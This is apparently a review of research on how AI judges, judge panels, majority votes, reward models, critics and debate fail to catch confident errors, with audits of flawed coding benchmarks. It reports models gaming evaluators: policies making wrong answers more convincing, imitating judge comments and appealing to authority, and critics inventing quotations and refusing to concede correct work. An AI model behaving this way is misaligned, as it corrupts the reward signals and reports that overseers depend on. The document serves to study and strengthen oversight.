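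Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Choosing the best judge from each company lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's measured accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of it, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

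Some of this correlation could come from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with finer groups. But disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of which items are hard for models, and the human majority may be wrong on contested items. The RewardBench result is the most convincing of the four because it does not depend on a human majority. Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes out of ten. Kohli had to estimate this by drawing labels at random from each item's label totals, which treats the annotators as interchangeable and may hide biases that particular annotators share.

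Other measurements also show correlated errors. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Having one checker judge more answers to the same question also adds less information than the number of answers suggests. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one question, so by Kish's formula the eight failures carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of that correlation, too, may come from the difficulty of the question.

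### Training a policy to convince the panel

These correlations come from fixed sets of items that nobody had optimized to fool the judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examines what happens to a panel when a policy trains on one judge's verdicts. The policy was a small model, Qwen3-4B, that answered grade-school math problems. Zhou made it answer in a fixed format without lengthy reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%.

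The same model then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. For each of 128 training questions it wrote four answers, and training made the answers it approved more likely than those it rejected. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used the results. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

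Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. They were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou instead rewarded the policy for matching the correct answers, approval stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm, caused the inflation.

Zhou then showed the answers to judges from other companies, which had played no part in the training.

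| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy judging itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel unanimously approved an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Correlation between the judges explains only part of the 55% in the table. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have unanimously approved 47%, because training on one judge's verdicts had made the answers more convincing to each of the others.

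Using the panel itself as the reward made the problem worse. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for answers that all three judges approved, accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three approved rose from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers approved by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge not used in this training, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Why counting approvals differently does not help

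A developer might try other rules for combining the votes, such as requiring seven approvals out of nine or giving some judges more weight. Zhou proves that any rule fails in the same way if it accepts unanimously approved answers and an additional approval can never turn acceptance into rejection. Majority votes, unanimity and weighted totals with positive weights all meet these conditions.

The proof assumes that all the judges respond to one shared signal s, which measures how plausible a wrong answer looks. Let q_i(s) be the chance that judge i approves a wrong answer with plausibility s. Each q_i either rises with s or stays the same, and the judges' remaining differences are independent. The argument then has two steps:

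1. If s increases, no judge becomes less likely to approve. Since extra approvals never count against an answer, the panel does not become less likely to accept it either.
2. Every rule in the class accepts when all the judges approve, so the chance of acceptance is at least q_1(s) × q_2(s) × … × q_n(s). As each factor approaches 1, so does the product.

If nine independent judges each have a 99% chance of approving a very plausible wrong answer, the panel will accept it 91% of the time even when approval must be unanimous. Requiring more approvals still helps screen out less plausible wrong answers, but training makes answers more plausible, which weakens every voting rule of this kind.

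The conclusion assumes a shared signal, which the proof does not establish. Zhou's measurements only partly support that assumption. The three judges' approvals of wrong answers had correlations between 0.29 and 0.38, so the judges also responded to things they did not share. If one judge reliably rejected the plausible wrong answers, the assumption would fail, and a panel requiring unanimity would reject those answers too.

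### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to build such a judge from the same model. A judge told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. This test used only 128 questions, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer. On the full test set, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers had a similar false positive rate and accepted 97% of the correct answers.

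A judge that reaches its own answer independently can approve a wrong one only by making the same mistake. This gives an upper limit:

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on those questions

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason freely, so its limit was 7%. The 71.9% was far above this, so Zhou concluded that the judge's recomputed solution was influenced by the answer it had been shown. Most of the judge's remaining mistakes become rejections of correct answers. In the training experiments, such false negatives did much less harm than exploitable false positives.

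The remedy also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge that solved the problems itself approved none of about 380 wrong answers, and training did not change this. The remedy prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution first only works if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming experiment, Zhou generated 16 programs per problem and kept one that the judge approved. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the approval rate of the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 59 percentage points without this requirement and 64 with it. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, the requirement reduced the excess from 38 points to 23. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice. And if the judge and the policy have learned the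 same misconception, their answers will match, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint about models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Zhou deliberately held accuracy down in the main experiment. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as the policy, approval became inflated in three of five runs. In that repetition, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems itself could use 2,048, so some of the remedy's advantage there may come from having more room to calculate.

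### When a model votes on its own answers

Some developers use majority votes to train a model on questions for which they have no answer key. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards answers that match it. The votes all come from one model rather than from different judges, so the model's blind spots are present in every vote.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, with the usual penalty for drift, each round of full optimization for the current labels multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1 / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 1, a share of 40% rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. They also prove that the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer,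 whether it is right or wrong, provided that the majority never changes and every step increases its share.

Whether training on majority-vote labels helps depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. Wang and colleagues trained five models on such labels for mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
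| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | training collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

On MATH-500, where the models write their own answers, all five improved, including the Llama model, which started at 40.3%. One likely reason is that wrong answers vary more when there are no options to choose from. The correct answer can then be the most common one even if the model gives it less than half the time.

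Even when training on majority votes helps at first, the gains may not last. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained this way initially kept pace with one trained on correct answers. Then its reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the model's test results fell. The most stable settings they tried only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to nearly every question, so the votes became almost unanimous. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer is 1.

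An experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) comes close to testing the value of recognizing errors. It compared training on correct labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. Performance soon deteriorated with the full set of majority-vote labels but stabilized without the wrong ones. Identifying the wrong labels required the correct answers, so a developer without an answer key could not use this method. As a substitute, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving more weight to votes that an external tool has verified. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the votes are least reliable where a developer is least likely to have an answer key.

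Wrong majorities do not always cause harm. He and colleagues trained a model on each of six problems separately, where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed. These experiments rewarded confidence directly instead of counting votes. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model becoming more decisive in general, which helps on any problem where its top answer is right. They also found that training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise reports that collapse gets worse as the number of training problems grows.

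### How a reward model can make random errors permanent

Random errors in a reward mostly cancel out during training if the evaluator judges each new output afresh. A reward model, however, is trained on a limited set of labels and then stays fixed while the policy trains, so if it scores some type of output too high, it does so every time. Even if the original labeling errors were random, the result is a systematic error that the policy can exploit.

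Suppose people compare each of 1,000 types of poor output with better output five times, and 25% of their labels are wrong at random. Each type has about a 0.1% chance of winning all five comparisons, so on average one of the 1,000 will do so. A reward model that fits these labels closely may give that type a high score, and optimizing for the score could then make the AI produce more of it.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this in an early experiment with simulated annotators. One set of labels came from 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of the labels then flipped at random. Another came from GPT-4 with a single, consistent set of instructions. Stronger optimization on the noisy labels at first improved the policy and then made it worse, as it did with labels from people. No such decline appeared with the consistent labels. People preferred the answers of the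 policy trained on noisy labels to those of an older OpenAI model 43% of the time. The rate was 50% for the policy trained on consistent labels and 44% for the policy before either training.

Dubois and colleagues hypothesize that variability in the labels degraded the reward model. In support, they found the decline strongest when they combined random label flips with varied annotators, though it also seemed to occur with flips alone. The experiment does not show that a consistent annotator is safe, because GPT-4's own biases would also be consistent, and a test that used GPT-4 as the judge would miss them.

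Panels are useful if the developer combines the votes before training the reward model. If each annotator errs independently 25% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 16% of the time and a majority of nine only 5%. Averaging several trained reward models protects less. Zhou cites two early studies of such ensembles, by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), as showing that they reduce the exploitation of errors without eliminating it. Reward models trained on the same labels will probably disagree where their errors come from accidents of their own training, but they can all learn a bias that the labels share.

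### When averaging works, and how to test it

A majority vote removes errors when most evaluators would be right about the item and their mistakes on it are independent. High average accuracy is not enough, because evaluators who are each right about 95% of items can all be wrong about the same 5%. Both conditions must still hold as training changes the policy's outputs.

Developers can test a panel on items with known answers by recording which evaluators get each one wrong and calculating the number of effective votes. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. He recommends caution if there are fewer effective votes than half the size of the panel. For nine judges, that happens whenever the correlation between their errors is above 0.125.

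This threshold is too lenient for small panels. With three judges, it raises a warning only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. Zhou's three judges would have passed, because their correlations on wrong answers made them worth about 1.8 independent votes. Yet they unanimously approved more than half of those answers. Developers should also measure how often the panel unanimously approves answers known to be wrong, and compare this rate with the product of the judges' individual false positive rates. If the panel's rate is much higher than the product, the judges share blind spots. If the product is high, each judge is too easy to convince, and making them more independent will not be enough.

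Evaluators that check in different ways are more likely to fail on different items than are several models that all read the same answer. A panel might combine a program that runs the code, a model that solves the problem before looking at the answer, and a person with access to the sources. By Kish's formula, halving the correlation among nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Adding nine more judges at the original correlation would raise the number only to 2.4.

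An auditor has to test a panel, like a single evaluator, on outputs from the trained policy, as in Zhou's hidden check. If the panel approves none of 300 wrong answers from that policy, the auditor can be 95% confident that the panel approves fewer than about 1% of such answers.

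## Critics and debate: can an opponent expose an error the evaluator is sure about?

A single objection might reveal an error that most voters share, which a vote cannot do. A developer can train a second model, called a critic, to argue that the policy's output is wrong, and show its argument to the evaluator before the verdict. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, often over several rounds. In both setups, the evaluator does not have to suspect a mistake, because the opponent is rewarded for finding one.

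Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, built this incentive into the rewards. The policy writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic writes a short attack on it, and a weaker model reads both and gives eight separate verdicts. If r is the share of verdicts that accept the solution, then

policy's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

With six acceptances out of eight, the policy earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic gains most by turning the judge against a solution, right or wrong, that the judge would otherwise have accepted without hesitation. The method therefore depends on a premise of the original debate proposal (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

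### Looking for errors without an opponent

Evaluators can also look for errors themselves, but people who start from a model's answer tend to find support for it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. When GPT-4 was wrong, their online research made them more confident in its answer. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that it must be correct.

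Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Experts reviewed the research questions for the items GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the truth. Nothing rewarded GPT-4 for exposing its own mistakes, so the experiment does not test a critic.

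GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done as well by accepting all of them. In training, an evaluator who accepts every answer is useless because right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also explains part of an earlier success, in which Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts for a test of factual knowledge, people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who reached a wrong one (4.5 compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question they can. The pattern may also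 have arisen because harder questions led to longer conversations, and it did not appear in a reading test from the same work.

Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing debate in a preliminary experiment with 192 people. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it and 73% for people who also read a short argument for each answer. The difference between 73% and 75% was not statistically significant. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which people using a more elaborate method did better than people who simply read a leading model's preferred answer.

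### Four kinds of confident error

Whether a critic can help depends on why the evaluator is wrong.

| Cause of the error | Example | What a critic can do | What a critic cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked detail | A number changes between two lines of a solution | Point to the line | Help an evaluator who cannot follow the line |
| Missing information | A source that the evaluator never saw contradicts the answer | Quote the source | Reveal what it does not know, or prove a claim that the evaluator cannot check |
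| False background belief | The evaluator thinks that supersonic airliners never flew | Present evidence against the belief | Make the evaluator trust the evidence |
| Wrong standard | The evaluator prefers longer answers | Show that an output fails the evaluator's standard | Profit from correcting the standard, since its reward depends on satisfying it |

Critics help most when the evaluator has overlooked a detail, because the evaluator can often check the objection in seconds. When Kenton and colleagues used a deliberately weakened judge, nearly all of the critic's valid objections were about numbers or terms that the policy had copied incorrectly.

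Even a very capable evaluator can miss an error when it lacks the relevant information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looked up three passages to answer a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages did not give the cost. A model that judged this reply without the passages found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

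Kumar and colleagues asked three models whether 1,100 claims were supported by their source documents. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50%. The three models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Access to the documents therefore mattered much more than the choice of model.

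A critic with access to the source may need to quote only a little of it. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source text found 98% as many errors as with the full text. A critic that sees only the output is much less useful. When Kumar and colleagues added a program that looked for contradictions within an answer, the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

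Criticism from a model that lacks the necessary information can also make outputs worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers in response to criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions those answers were supposed to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the models to revise without any criticism raised the share to 87%.

These results come from a company's preprint and involve only AI judges. Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions they had recorded before the relevant experiments, and only 32 met the threshold they set. The large effect of seeing the source is better supported than the theory behind those predictions.

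An evaluator can be told about an error and still be unable to check it. A critic could have told the evaluators that the robot hand was only in front of the ball, but the flat picture would have looked the same. The evaluators would have needed a second camera angle or a reason to trust the critic.

An evaluator's wrong standard is the hardest error for a critic to fix. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find factual errors in summaries of news articles. Given the article, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they also gave it a correct human-written summary, it flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A critic rewarded for convincing this judge could win by attacking true sentences whose content is missing from the human-written summary. The developer can correct the standard, for example by telling the judge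 what counts as an error, but the critic has no incentive to do so.

### Debaters who know what the judge does not

Many early debate experiments dealt with missing information. The debaters argued over a question about a story that the judge could not read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates in 2022 without full access to the text did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) then found that when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to Kenton and colleagues, this worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

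*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debaters that had no private information. In that setting, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

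Recchia and colleagues list self-critique, which Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2022, among the main methods for supervising a model stronger than its evaluator. In self-critique, the model that produced the output also gives the evaluator objections to it, so the method has the same difficulty as debate between equally informed models. The critic must notice something the evaluator missed, and the evaluator must be able to recognize that the objection is right.

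### Judges who already hold a belief

Two later experiments tested whether debate can change the minds of people who already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, rated their confidence, and then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In other sessions, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random.

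In 448 debates, participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and skeptical participants, so neither group's starting beliefs seem to have kept debate from helping.

The sessions with one adviser show why the other side needs a chance to answer. When the adviser disputed a correct verdict, participants abandoned it 51% of the time. An unopposed critic willing to attack correct outputs could do similar damage.

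Carro and colleagues tested beliefs about less familiar subjects, such as exascale computers and molecules that mirror those found in nature. Participants first gave their view on a general question, for example whether anyone had developed supersonic aircraft that could fly reliably. They then chose between two statements about a related detail, such as US policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s, and read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

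Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged such debates individually. A single adviser did not help the 80 people in another group, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate helped people who began with the false general belief more, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the wrong statement.

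Debate also made confidence more informative. Across two of the experiments combined, 61% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. This could help a developer who wants to discount unsure verdicts, although about a quarter of the confident ones were still wrong.

These people's confidence before the debate averaged 58, so most of them were not confidently wrong to begin with. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The trial shows that debate can correct weakly held mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, but it is weaker evidence about an experienced evaluator who is certain of a verdict.

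AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges already knew many of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates. They also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not so much that the judge cannot evaluate their arguments.

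### Counting the verdicts a critic makes worse

A critic that corrects most of an evaluator's errors can still do more harm than good if it also attacks correct verdicts. The change in the number of right verdicts is

(wrong verdicts × share corrected) − (right verdicts × share overturned)

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 confident verdicts, of which 100 are wrong. If a critic gets the evaluator to correct 60 of those but also to reverse 5% of the 900 right ones, the evaluator gains 60 right verdicts and loses 45, so accuracy rises only from 90% to 91.5%. If 7% of the right verdicts were reversed instead, the evaluator would lose 63 and do better without the critic.

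The critic also has to examine all 1,000 items, because nothing marks the 100 that are wrong. If hearing the critic doubles the time spent on each item, the developer pays for the equivalent of 1,000 extra judgments to gain 15 correct verdicts. It would be cheaper to use the critic only on items the evaluator doubts, but that would miss every confident error.

The rates for this calculation come from the two experiments with people. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one, and 4 of the 38 who started with the right statement switched away from it. Rahman and colleagues report the rates separately for different levels of initial confidence. The table applies these rates to the evaluator with 100 wrong verdicts out of 1,000.

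| Source of the rates | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts afterward | Error rate above which debate helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 5% | 85 | 8% |
| Carro and colleagues | 35% | 11% | 160 | 23% |
| Rahman and colleagues, low confidence | 62% | 12% | 145 | 16% |
| Rahman and colleagues, moderate confidence | 50% | 20% | 232 | 29% |
| Rahman and colleagues, strong confidence | 33% | 13% | 185 | 28% |

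With any of the measured rates, debate would make this evaluator worse. It helped in the experiments because the participants were wrong so often at the start. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, most of the benefit went to judges who already had doubts. The rates imply that about 43% of low-confidence verdicts were initially wrong, and that debate raised accuracy on those items by about 20 points. Accuracy rose by about 11 points where confidence was moderate. Where confidence was strong, about 30% of the verdicts were initially wrong, but accuracy rose by only about 1 point.

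An evaluator who is right 90% of the time probably faces easier questions than these participants did, and may hold on to right verdicts more firmly. The table therefore shows a risk but doesn't predict the rates for such an evaluator. A developer can measure both rates on items with known answers before relying on a critic.

The number of right verdicts also understates what a critic can do for training. A critic that only argues against outputs can turn approvals into rejections, but not the reverse. If all 1,000 verdicts in the first example are approvals, 855 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones remain approved after the critique, so the share of approved outputs that are wrong falls from 10% to 4.5%. With the strong-confidence rates, it would still fall to 7.9%, even though the evaluator would make more mistakes overall. Reducing that share may be worth the additional false negatives, since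 they usually harm training less than exploitable false positives do.

### What happens when training continues

The critic could not expose the remaining 40 wrong outputs, and training may make such outputs more common. A test on a fixed set of items cannot show whether this happens. Kenton and colleagues therefore trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a critic, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The same model played both policy and critic, with different instructions, and learned both roles at once. The researchers checked the policy's final answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in training.

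Without the critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. It wrote solutions that imitated the judge's comments, appealed to authority or declared the problem faulty. About 90% of its solutions contained imitated comments 30% of the way through training. The reward from the judge kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With the critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the policy kept its gains. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a policy trained directly on correct answers. Keeping the gains matters more than the higher peak, because without known answers a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

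The critic had to learn alongside the policy. In preliminary tests, critics kept fixed during training did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. This fits the idea that training moves errors toward whatever the current evaluation misses, so the policy can also learn to make errors that a fixed critic misses.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. When it could write as much as it liked, its attacks grew longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalizing attacks longer than a set limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. They think critics will probably exploit the judge by default without some such restriction. But a short limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

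Telling the critic to be fair had little lasting effect. One version of the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because that lowered its reward. Instead it looked for skipped steps or quibbled over the wording of the problem. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's eight verdicts, which suggests the judge could still recognize many weak objections.

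Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, which made it easier to mislead. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the policy reply to the critic brought its accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, which already performed well without it.

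In another test, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from. A critic may therefore correctly identify an output as wrong and still fail to change a confident evaluator's verdict.

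All of these experiments used mathematics problems with definite answers, and training with a critic took more steps. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with less favorable results. The policy became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. The problems in that experiment were easier, and the policy could solve most of them at the start.

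### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

If an evaluator will not change a confident verdict, the rules of the debate can allow for the verdict being wrong. Hilton and Irving propose such a rule for errors that are rare but unidentified. In their debate, a proponent argues that a statement is true and an opponent tries to refute it. The debate breaks the statement into simpler questions for a person to answer.

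Under the rule, the opponent chooses a class of questions that makes up at most a share ε of all questions, and can replace the person's answer to any of them with any other answer. If both debaters play perfectly, the proponent can win only with an argument that holds up no matter which share ε of the answers is wrong. Those possibilities include the person's real errors, so nobody has to identify them.

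Suppose ε is 1% and each line of argument relies on a different type of question, with each type making up 0.4% of all questions. The opponent can overwrite the answers behind two lines of argument but not three, so the proponent needs three independent lines, each sufficient by itself. A true statement supported by only two will lose, so the rule rejects some true statements to protect against confident approval of false ones.

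ε is hard to choose because the guarantee fails if it is smaller than the person's real error rate, and the opponent can defeat almost any argument if it is too large. The result also depends on whether ε is measured over ordinary questions or only over those that trained debaters raise.

A commenter raised another problem with the example of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so the opponent could overwrite every relevant answer and stay within the limit. The proponent would then lose unless it could prove the statement without the person's help. Counting only the questions that arise in the debate would make the relevant ones a larger share, but the person's error rate on those questions would still be an assumption.

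The rule is also hard to carry out, because a full list of the chosen questions would be far too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of the opponent at the start and asking that copy whether each question belongs to the class. Testing the copy on random questions can then show whether it selects too many. The copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, and they have no complete solution to this.

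The guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real opponents could expose only patterns of error simple enough to describe efficiently. This may be less of a limitation than it seems, because the errors a policy most easily learns to exploit also follow simple patterns.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic might know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated. A critic that picks a step at random has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge will examine a sound step and may become more confident in the argument.

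Carro and colleagues cite prover-estimator debate as a response to this problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover can then challenge an estimate. The estimator can express doubt about the whole argument without identifying the false step.

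In the example, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

The protocol's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions change little when the estimates change slightly. This argument would not qualify, because lowering each estimate from 100% to 99% changes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. An honest prover would need an argument that depends less on every step being exactly right, and some true claims may not have one.

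Some errors come from how evidence is combined rather than from any single step. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle safety assessments that combine many related pieces of evidence. Suppose two tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous AI system. If they fail independently, both will miss it 1% of the time, but if they always fail together, both will miss it 10% of the time. The report on each test may be correct, so a critic may have no false statement to point to. The critic can object that the tests share an assumption, but the evaluator still has to judge how much their failures overlap.

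## Audits and incidents: undetected grading errors in systems in use

An audit tests an evaluator on a whole batch of verdicts, whereas a critic challenges one verdict at a time. Three audits published in 2026 covered benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare models. Benchmarks are not normally used to train models, so an error in one need not affect what any model learns. But their graders work much like the checkers used in training, and experts had vetted the problems in all three cases.

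### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems. A model receives the description of a real bug and the code containing it, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Eighteen months later, it re-examined 138 of the 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

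Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a fix without a function of that name fails even if it repairs the bug. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that nobody asked the model to add.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Problems whose tests are too lenient were probably among those 362, because models appear to solve them, so the audit was less likely to find this kind of error.

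OpenAI started investigating because progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the problems were the cause. GPT-5.2 had also raised suspicion by solving 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

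OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public problems, but retracted this advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those problems are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 problems. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each problem, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

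Others had noticed the problem independently. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. In the discussion, one person described auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. They reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

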